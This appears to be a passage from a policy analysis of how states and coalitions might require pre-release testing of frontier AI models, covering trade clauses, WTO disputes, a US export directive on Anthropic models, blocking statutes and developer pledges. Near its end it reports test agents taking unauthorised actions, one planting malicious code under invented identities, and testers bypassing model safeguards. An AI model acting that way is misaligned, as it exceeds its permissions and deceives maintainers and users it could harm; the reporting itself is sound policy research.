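| Agreement | What it protects | Room for regulators |
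|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific pact (CPTPP), article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software | No express exception for inspections, but general exceptions apply and software for critical infrastructure falls outside the clause |
| US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), article 19.16 | Source code and the algorithms expressed in it | Regulators may demand them for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, with safeguards against disclosure |
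| EU-UK trade agreement, article 207 | Source code | Exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators protecting the public online |

Each clause protects only companies from the countries in the agreement. Australia and Singapore belong to the CPTPP, but the United States does not, so the CPTPP clause would not protect code that OpenAI owns in California. Canada has a more immediate problem because it signed the Call for Control and has an obligation to the United States under the USMCA clause.

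Canada could argue that each pre-deployment test is a "specific examination". The American government could reply that the exception is for individual inquiries and that the clause forbids demanding code before every sale. Both readings are plausible. Canada could avoid this dispute by not asking for source code, since testers can learn a great deal from a version with reduced safeguards running on the developer's own computers.

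Whether a state may demand the model's parameters is less clear. Parameters are numbers that training produces rather than code that a programmer writes, so they do not fit the usual meaning of source code. A developer might still argue that they express an algorithm, which the USMCA defines broadly as a sequence of steps for solving a problem.

Governments have become less certain about these clauses as AI has spread. New Zealand stopped including them in its agreements after a tribunal found in 2021 that the CPTPP clause breached the country's founding treaty with the Māori, according to the WTO. Māori technology experts had warned about biased assumptions in algorithms. In 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for a similar clause in WTO talks, saying Congress needed room to regulate technology companies.

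### American trade deals in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has obtained new promises on digital trade through bilateral deals. In August 2025, the EU and the United States agreed to address unjustified barriers to digital trade, although the EU insists that it can still enforce its own laws. That November, South Korea promised that its rules for digital services would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. A fair testing rule would not break either promise, but the American government might dispute that a particular rule was fair.

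Malaysia went further in October 2025, when it agreed to consult the United States before making a digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardise essential American interests. It also agreed not to make American companies hand over source code as a condition of doing business. The promise to consult might apply to a testing treaty, if the treaty counts as a digital trade agreement. Consultation would give Washington time to object before Malaysia joined, but not a veto.

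Trade agreements could also help a coalition. A Lowy Institute commentary, retold in Huxiu's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), argues that regional groups can make AI rules binding by attaching them to market access. Its examples include the digital agreement south-east Asian countries are preparing. Coalition members could use such an agreement to accept one another's tests, but it would not bind the United States or China.

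### What happens without an appeals body

The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. It did so for the 100th time on 25 September 2026, according to *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026). A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body with no judges. *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reported that governments had done this 25 times by September. The United States has itself appealed a ruling on its tax credits, according to *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (SUFE).

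If an American complaint against Norway's testing rule succeeded, Norway could appeal in the same way and keep the rule. The United States would then have no WTO permission to retaliate, although it could impose tariffs anyway. Norway would have the same difficulty if it brought a complaint against the United States. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that Brazil asked for a panel in November over American duties on its products, but the United States could appeal any ruling it disliked.

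China would be in a stronger legal position than the United States. It belongs to an interim arrangement whose members send appeals to arbitrators and accept the result. The arrangement has 62 members, including the EU, Canada and Australia, and covers 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The United States has not joined. If China won a case against a Canadian testing rule, Canada could not avoid the decision by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges. A coalition that wrote its rule mainly for American developers could therefore face a more effective complaint from China.

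A final ruling against Norway would direct it to change its law, but would not itself cancel the law or force Norway to admit a model. If Norway refused, the winning country could ask to withdraw trade benefits of equal value. This remedy favours large economies. After the betting dispute, arbitrators let Antigua suspend $21 million a year of American intellectual property rights, but Antigua is not known to have used that power, and the United States kept its restrictions.

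Most disagreements over technical rules never reach a ruling. Governments have notified about 56,000 such measures since 1995, and the responsible WTO committee has discussed about 830 concerns. Only 11 disputes led to a ruling, according to the WTO. The EU notified its AI Act as a draft in 2021, and members debated it in the committee from March 2022 to June 2023, including whether regulators might obtain source code. A coalition could also notify a testing rule as a draft. The American and Chinese governments could then propose equivalent tests, and the coalition would have a record of having considered them.

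## How can a home state stop its developers from complying, and what is its case?

A home state can quickly make it illegal for its developers to take part in a foreign test. In June 2026, a single letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide the same evening. A government can also forbid its companies to obey foreign regulators, or threaten the regulators' countries. The US case for keeping control is partly persuasive, especially on the theft of models, but most of it is a better argument for setting conditions on foreign testing than for banning it.

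### The Fable 5 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

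Export controls usually concern goods or designs that leave the country. American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. National Law Review (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model. The Biden administration had issued a general rule on exporting the parameters of advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

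The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company, which had an obvious interest in the result, later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws.

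The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An American firm may employ Indian engineers, and its software may send requests to the model with no person logging in. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, points out that sorting users by nationality was impractical on a shared cloud service.

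On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped harmless requests more often than before.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models. The company promised American officials earlier access to powerful new models so that they could test capabilities and safeguards before release. An export control had helped the US government obtain much of what the signatories of the Call for Control want, though only for itself and only as a promise.

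### Access for foreign government testers

The directive, as RUSI and Anthropic report it, makes no exception for foreign governments' testers. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but its British staff were foreign nationals and so fell under the directive's wording. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported that by 15 June Downing Street was lobbying for a British exemption. No exemption for the institute became public before the order ended.

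The institute tested Mythos 5 even though the government had limited that model to selected American organisations, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Its access seems to have depended on goodwill rather than a written rule, and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September without a British test. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but nobody had confirmed this, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

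Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director explicitly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico story cited in Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

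Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports an unnamed American official's explanation that the developers were American companies and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Yet only weeks earlier, the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either American testers had gone first, or the policy was newer than the official claimed.

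On 11 October, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cited a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its decision to block the British tests. Britain is a close US ally and has the best-funded institute of its kind, yet its access still depended on decisions in Washington that changed within weeks. Kenya or Kazakhstan would probably have less influence over such decisions.

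The US government has often influenced developers without a formal order. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. In July CNBC's sources said developers would need government approval for their partner lists. A White House official replied that participation was "voluntary", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. After the Fable 5 directive, developers have good reason to treat such requests as more than suggestions.

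### When a coalition's test becomes illegal

Suppose Norway requires a test before OpenAI may sell a new model there, and the US government issues an order like the one in June. Sending a version with reduced safeguards to Oslo would be an export, and inviting Norwegian testers to San Francisco would be a deemed export. Wilful violations of American export controls carry up to 20 years in prison, so OpenAI's managers would be very unlikely to obey Norway instead.

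An order that broad would also keep the model from Norwegian customers, so Norway would have no sale to regulate. But OpenAI would lose every foreign customer and, if it could not sort users by nationality, its American ones too. The US government could avoid most of these losses by forbidding access only for foreign testers, which is close to what it requested in September. Norway could respond by keeping the model off its market. American officials would then be giving up an American company's sales to prevent a test, and they might reconsider if the market were large enough.

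If an American evaluator ran the test, following the pattern of the audit agreement with China, no foreigner would get access to the model. The government might still restrict the detailed results, especially if they explained how to carry out an attack, but it would have more trouble justifying a ban on telling Norway that the model had passed.

### Blocking statutes in Europe and China

A blocking statute forbids companies to obey specified foreign rules, whereas an export control forbids a particular transfer. The United States has a few narrow blocking statutes. A 1977 law forbids American companies to join certain foreign boycotts, such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel, and the 2012 law on the EU's airline charge let the transportation secretary forbid airlines to comply.

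The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996, after the US Congress passed laws that penalised foreign companies for some kinds of business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids European companies from complying with the American laws listed in its annex. It also stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws and lets companies sue to recover losses the laws cause them. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if disobeying the American laws would seriously damage its interests. In 2018 the EU added the sanctions that Trump had restored against Iran to the annex.

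Those sanctions led to the main ruling on the statute. Telekom Deutschland supplied telephone and internet services to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. It ended the contracts in November 2018, soon after the sanctions returned. Telekom's parent company earned about half of its turnover in the United States. The bank sued, and a German court asked the European Court of Justice what the statute required.

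The judges ruled in December 2021 that the ban on compliance applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply. A company may normally end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it is obeying the sanctions, it has to prove another motive. The judges also told the German court to consider whether keeping the contracts in force would cause Telekom disproportionate losses, and whether it had asked the Commission for permission to comply.

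The statute therefore left Telekom with no safe option, and it did not keep European business in Iran. Total, Siemens and Maersk all withdrew or cut back in 2018 because they had far more to lose in the United States. An American blocking statute against foreign AI tests would probably work better than the European one, since OpenAI's managers, staff and most valuable property are in the country that would enforce it.

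China adopted counterpart rules in January 2021. Its commerce ministry may forbid compliance with foreign laws that unjustifiably restrict Chinese companies' normal business with third countries. A company harmed by another party's compliance can sue that party in a Chinese court. These rules would not clearly cover a Norwegian rule about DeepSeek's sales in Norway, since no third country is involved. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 forbids helping to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies. A test that applied to every developer should not count as discriminatory, but Chinese officials would interpret the law.

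China's controls on data and technology would be more useful for stopping a test. The Data Security Law, also from 2021, bars anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. A scientific institute might not count as such an agency, but a regulator with power to fine developers could. China also keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export without a licence. In 2020 it added some recommendation algorithms, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok, and it could add the parameters of frontier models too.

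Many Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, so a foreign institute can download and test those models after release without asking anyone. The institute would still need the developer's help, and perhaps the Chinese government's permission, to test a model before release.

### A company caught between two orders

A court will not automatically excuse a company from an order because another country's law forbids compliance. After Americans sued two French aircraft makers over a crash in Iowa, the companies argued that a French blocking statute forbade them to hand over documents. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that the statute did not remove an American court's power to order disclosure. It said the court should weigh how important the documents were, whether the information was available another way, and what each country had at stake.

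English judges take a similar approach. In 2019 the Court of Appeal upheld an order that Bank Mellat, another Iranian bank, disclose customers' details even though Iranian law made disclosure a crime. The judges considered how likely a prosecution was and relied on restrictions on who could see the documents.

A company has a better excuse if its government required the conduct. Chinese makers of vitamin C used this defence when American buyers sued them for fixing prices, and the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed their account. A jury still found against them in 2013 and put the damages at about $54 million, before they were tripled under American competition law. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that judges should consider a foreign government's account of its own law respectfully but need not accept it. In 2021 an appeals court threw the case out because it found that Chinese law had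 required the companies to coordinate their prices. The London reinsurers in the *Hartford* case had no such excuse, since British law merely allowed what they did.

OpenAI would have a much stronger case in a Norwegian court with a formal American order than with a telephone call from the White House, because it could not easily claim that American law prevented a test if officials had only made a request. The judges would probably also ask whether OpenAI had applied for an export licence.

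Even a good excuse for not testing would protect the company only from a penalty. Norway could still keep the untested model off its market, as the United States keeps out food when a foreign government blocks an inspection.

### American pressure over digital rules

The second Trump administration has objected to foreign digital rules since its first weeks. Many of its best-known steps were threats, which news reports often mix with the measures it took:

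| Date | Step | Threat or measure? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Trump tells officials to consider tariffs over foreign digital taxes, fines and rules | Threat |
| June 2025 | Trump breaks off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax | Measure; Canada dropped the tax two days later |
| July 2025 | The US opens a trade investigation of Brazil that includes digital trade, and imposes an extra 40 percent tariff | Measure |
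| August 2025 | Trump promises tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries that keep digital taxes or rules | Threat |
| December 2025 | The US trade representative names European companies that could face fees or restrictions, including the AI developer Mistral | Threat |
| December 2025 | The State Department bars former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners from the country | Measure |

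Trump's order imposing the Brazilian tariff complained about both Brazilian judges' demands on American social media companies and the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency law behind that tariff does not authorise tariffs. The trade investigation rested on a different law, so Trump still had other ways to carry out such threats.

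The visa bans concerned online speech. American officials blamed Breton for the EU's Digital Services Act and accused the campaigners of pressing platforms to censor Americans. The bans did little economic damage, but a regulator who travels to the United States or has family there may take them seriously.

The PROTECT USA Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would forbid many American companies from complying with foreign rules that require them to check their supply chains for environmental and human rights abuses. Congress could similarly forbid AI developers from complying with foreign testing rules. A bill in Wyoming would let Americans sue foreign governments over censorship orders, although a state probably cannot remove the immunity that federal law gives those governments. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned technology companies that they might break existing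 American law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy European or British rules.

American pressure over AI rules in particular has been mostly verbal. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The American mission to the EU then objected to the draft Code of Practice under the AI Act. When Burnham proposed a single set of global principles in September 2026, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. In December 2025 the US suspended a technology agreement with Britain that covered AI, but reportedly over Britain's digital tax, food standards and other trade disputes. The US is not known to have imposed a tariff or visa ban in response to a foreign AI law.

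The pressure has had uneven results. Canada gave way immediately. The EU postponed parts of the AI Act, but many European companies wanted that too. The Commission still fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, and in August 2026 it sent its first information requests to AI developers, including American ones. For a coalition that wants to test models, the withholding of access in September is more worrying than the tariff threats, because a government that is willing to bear a tariff can still be left without a model to test.

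### The case for home-state control

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the United States rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. He had said much the same at the UN a year earlier. McBride and Thierer (2025) make the argument more fully in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. They welcome talks between governments but think it would be foolish for the United States to accept binding limits, because they expect illiberal states to ignore or cheat on an agreement and use the time to catch up.

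This is a serious objection to a treaty that slows American development. It is weaker against a rule about sales in Norway, which would not stop a training run in Texas and would apply equally to DeepSeek's Norwegian sales. But an American company would still lose customers if people could download an untested Chinese model while the American one was held back for testing. An Indian Express article points out that Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and concludes that an arrangement without China would become a Western club.

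The risk of theft is probably the strongest American argument. Each institute that holds a version of the model with reduced safeguards is another place to steal it from. If 20 institutes each had an independent 1 percent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 percent. Testing in a single joint laboratory or on the developer's own computers would greatly reduce that risk. The September request also had a more limited purpose, which was to give American officials time to secure their country's systems first. That justifies the United States going first, but hospitals and banks in other countries run similar software and would also like time to prepare.

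Foreign testing can cause accidents as well. Ticong describes a British test in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept the code. A person rejected it, and investigators found no harm. The institute running the test had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's safeguards. The US government could reasonably demand better containment before it let such a model leave the country. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests led to worse break-ins, so American control would not have removed the danger.

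McBride and Thierer also doubted that states could check compliance, because checking would require deep access to models, data and code that nobody was likely to grant. Events have partly contradicted them, since by September 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers access to models at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information. But a year later the White House made such access harder to get, which fits their prediction better.

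Supporters of home-state control can also appeal to democracy. American voters can remove a president who regulates OpenAI badly, but they have no vote on a Norwegian regulator. Norwegians can answer that they have no vote in the United States either, though an American model may harm them. If each government decides what may be sold on its territory, voters in both countries keep some control. The June directive was also a poor example of accountable government, because officials withdrew a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use, and did so with a brief letter. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

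McBride and Thierer ask who would decide what "safe" or "fair" means, and they worry that foreigners would press Americans to give up some of their constitutional protection for speech. Governments disagree about fairness and political speech, but they disagree much less about whether a model should help someone spread a disease. A coalition could therefore answer most of this objection by testing only for a few severe dangers.

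Conflicting rules would burden developers. If 20 countries each required a different three-week test, and the tests could not overlap, a developer would wait more than a year. A shared test would avoid most of that delay, which gives American companies a reason to prefer a coalition to 20 separate regulators. But if a model would stay ahead of its rivals for three months, even a single three-week test would take away almost a quarter of its lead. McBride and Thierer note that some companies have already refused to release models in Europe because of its rules, and Europeans lose from that as well.

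A coalition with a large enough market could in effect veto American releases. It would have no legal power over sales in the United States, but a developer that wanted to launch everywhere on the same day might wait for the coalition's approval. American officials would have more reason to object if the coalition could delay a test indefinitely or demand changes unrelated to safety. A fixed deadline and narrow grounds for refusal would limit this power but not remove it.

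Home-state control can also hurt the home state. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the June order with American attempts to restrict strong encryption exports in the 1990s. Those controls failed once good encryption was freely available around the world, and they put American companies at a disadvantage. Frontier models are easier to control for now, because customers reach most of them through the developer's servers and few people own the hardware to run them. But according to the article, EU officials are likely to treat the shutdown as support for their plans to depend less on foreign AI. If customers leave for that reason, the United States will have less access to withhold.

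The argument for home-state control would also protect Chinese developers, because Beijing could use it to keep DeepSeek's models from American testers.

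## Can developers bind themselves without their governments?

A developer can commit to testing that its home state refuses to require. If OpenAI signed a contract to let a Norwegian institute test every new model, the contract would bind the company even if the United States never joined a treaty. But most of the promises developers have made about testing are public pledges or informal agreements, which are hard to enforce. A home state can also forbid a developer to keep its promise, even if the promise is a contract.

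The forms differ mainly in who can act when a developer breaks its word:

| Form of promise | Who could enforce it? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a testing institute | The institute | Compensation, or an order to provide access |
| Signed code with regulatory benefits | The regulator that grants the benefits | Loss of the benefits, and fines if the company also broke the law |
| Public pledge | Usually nobody, sometimes a consumer protection agency | An order to stop misleading people |
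| Licence or procurement term | The government that issued the licence or bought the model | Suspension, cancellation or exclusion from later contracts |

### A contract with an institute

Suppose OpenAI agrees to give a Norwegian institute a version of each new model with reduced safeguards 30 days before launch, then launches a model without doing so. The institute could sue for breach of contract, but courts normally award only enough money to cover the claimant's loss. The institute may have lost only the wages it paid testers who had nothing to test, while most of the risk would fall on the public, who did not sign the contract.

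The two sides could instead agree in advance that the company will pay, say, €50 million for each untested launch. Under a 2015 ruling of the UK Supreme Court, English judges enforce such a clause unless the sum is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. The sum would have to be large to change the company's behaviour. If waiting for the test would cost OpenAI €200 million in sales, it might prefer to pay the €50 million.

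A contract can be easier to enforce abroad than a regulator's fine because the parties can agree to send disputes to private arbitrators. A 1958 convention requires courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, to enforce the arbitrators' decisions, with limited exceptions. A court in California that would not collect a Norwegian fine might therefore make OpenAI pay the same amount under a contract. OpenAI could object that the payment was a fine in disguise. It could also object that a safety test is not a commercial matter, because the United States, like China, applies the convention only to commercial disputes.

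An American ban on foreign testers would be a bigger obstacle. English courts normally excuse a party from a contractual duty that has become illegal in the country where the party must carry it out. The institute could reduce this risk by adding a promise not to launch in Norway without a test. An order like the Fable 5 directive could stop OpenAI from giving Norwegians access to the model, but it would not make delaying a Norwegian launch illegal. The US government would need something like a blocking statute for that.

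### What the British and American institutes have

No developer is known to have accepted a payment clause of this kind. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement, without a statutory basis. The British government signed memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. They cover the use of AI in public services as well as security research, and neither is legally binding.

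The American institute, now called CAISI, announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. They provided for access to major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on evaluating risks. These too were memorandums of understanding, which governments usually choose when they do not want to create enforceable duties. CAISI has leverage beyond these agreements because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export control on Anthropic in June 2026, whereas the British institute has no comparable power behind it.

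A foreign government gains no rights from an agreement between a developer and CAISI. It would have to negotiate its own agreement or persuade CAISI to share results.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. About two dozen companies had signed by early August, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers testing. No Chinese developer had signed.

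The Code defines its testing commitments more precisely than most voluntary promises do. For models with systemic risk, signatories must run their own tests and also bring in qualified independent evaluators, who may come from a private firm. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally by the time it puts the model on the market.

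If the Commission fines a signatory under the AI Act, it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account. The Commission cannot fine a signatory just for breaking the Code, but it can then look more closely at whether the company has broken the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act and must show in some other way that it does.

This arrangement works because the AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the Code. Norway, Kenya and Singapore could copy the Code, but without a similar law they would have no penalties to reduce in return for signing, and little reason to expect a reluctant developer to sign.

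### Terms of purchase and licences

A government can also require testing in its contracts to buy AI. Norway's hospitals, for example, could buy only models that an approved institute had tested, and cancel the contract if the developer supplied an untested update. OpenAI might accept these terms to win the sale. Under EU procurement law, a public buyer may exclude a company for up to three years after serious failures in an earlier public contract.

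Governments can attach similar conditions to licences, such as those for processing health records, and suspend a licence after a breach. But if a company needs the licence to sell its model at all, its consent means little, and the condition is effectively a market-access rule. Procurement conditions are more clearly voluntary but also more limited, because a developer that objects to the test can give up government customers and keep the rest.

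### The Paris call

Governments and developers signed the same text in the Paris call of 9 November 2026. According to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A developer that refused a test could plausibly claim to have kept that promise. If it had never given a Kenyan institute access, it could also argue that existing practice did not require it to start.

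Other parts of the declaration are firmer. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, stages that the AI Act may not cover. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise. For OpenAI, the competent authority might well be American, although the US government did not sign. The declaration has no penalties for breaking these promises.

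Even the official copies of the declaration differ. The Canadian Prime Minister's copy lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch copy, published a day later, leaves out the Japanese developer Sakana AI and adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, probably because the declaration was open to new signatures. Unlike the Canadian copy, the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) name verification as an urgent priority. These differences are small, but a court interpreting a contract would need to know which version the companies had signed.

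*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the declaration, but Google, Meta and the Chinese government did not. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions without signing. Stanciuc also reported that the signatories set no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked enforcement power. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also said it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

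### The White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles

Google and Meta had already made a promise to their own government on 29 September 2026, when they joined Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and President Trump in a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor might check whether a company follows its own procedures without testing what its models can do. A market state would see the audit results only if the company or the US government shared them.

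The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December are even more general. King Charles III had convened AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland that September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran the confidential talks that followed. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system".

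The ten headings, reproduced in Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), include prudence at the frontier and human accountability, but not testing. One passage calls for developers and deployers to "share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). That could influence how people judge a company after an accident, but it does not specify what the company should do before a launch.

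Sources disagree on whether the companies signed. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called several of them signatories, citing the BBC. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reported that they had agreed to the principles but that none had formally signed. The disagreement has no legal consequences, since a signature would not have created a duty either.

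The Dumfries text implies that company promises are not enough for the worst dangers. It calls for international agreement on absolute limits for biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reported that Burnham hopes world leaders will ratify an agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

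### When a broken promise is deception

American law can make some public promises enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. If OpenAI falsely advertised that an independent institute had tested every model before launch, the FTC could bring a case. A promise to support testing "where appropriate" would be much harder to prove false. Promises about the future are also difficult to challenge as deceptive, because a company may have meant what it said and later changed its mind.

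Customers and foreign governments cannot sue under the FTC Act. A first case usually ends with an order to stop the deception, and the company risks large penalties only if it breaks the order. Facebook, for example, accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

The FTC has used this law to support foreign standards before. From 2000 to 2015, an arrangement called Safe Harbor let American companies receive personal data from Europe if they publicly certified that they followed certain privacy principles. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that made false claims about it. A coalition could ask AI developers for an equally precise public certificate. But the US government had agreed to Safe Harbor. The FTC's chairman warned companies in 2025 against weakening Americans' rights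 to satisfy European rules, so he might be reluctant to enforce a Norwegian test.

A developer could also bind itself through California law. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Anthropic wrote into its framework that the British institute would test every new model before launch, California could enforce that promise without the federal government's help. Anthropic could still remove the promise later, as long as it published the change and its reasons. The penalty is also small compared with the revenue from a major launch.

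A market state can also use its own consumer law, without depending on an American agency. Under a 2005 EU directive, a company that breaks a code of conduct it advertises as binding on itself can be found to have misled consumers, if the promise is firm and checkable and the breach is likely to affect what people buy.

### Were earlier promises kept?

According to Olson's *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, the summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 secured specific commitments from large developers to test their systems with safety institutes. But Politico reported in April 2024, five months after Bletchley, that most leading companies had not given the British institute access to their models before release. Access then improved, and later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

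In Seoul, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Most leading American developers did so. xAI published only a draft, then missed its own May deadline for a finished version.

Several safety reports came out only after people were already using the model:

- OpenAI launched its research agent, deep research, on 2 February 2025 and published the safety report on 25 February.
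- Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety document for it on 16 April. *Time* reported that August that Google had given the model to the British institute only after release.
- xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its safety report about six weeks later.

These delays were not necessarily breaches, because the promises were often vague about timing, and Google said its model was still experimental. But a report that arrives three weeks after a launch cannot help anyone decide whether to launch.

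Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had kept their promises to the Biden administration. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. On protecting models' parameters from theft, the average was only 17 percent. The researchers relied on public information, so a company with a low score may have kept its promise but said little about it, which still makes it hard for a foreign government to decide whom to trust.

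### Is voluntary access enough?

The British institute's record is the best argument for relying on consent. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined, but that the time its specialists needed to find a universal bypass rose from minutes to several hours across successive models. Developers would have improved their safeguards anyway, so the institute does not deserve all the credit. They still had practical reasons to cooperate, because the institute gave them skilled testers and detailed reports of flaws they could fix before release.

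Voluntary testing can also start sooner than testing required by law. Britain tested Claude Mythos Preview before the Commission's power to demand access took effect. A company may also show more to testers it trusts than to officials who can fine it. According to Freedom Bunker, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued at the September meeting in Scotland that each company is responsible for safe deployment.

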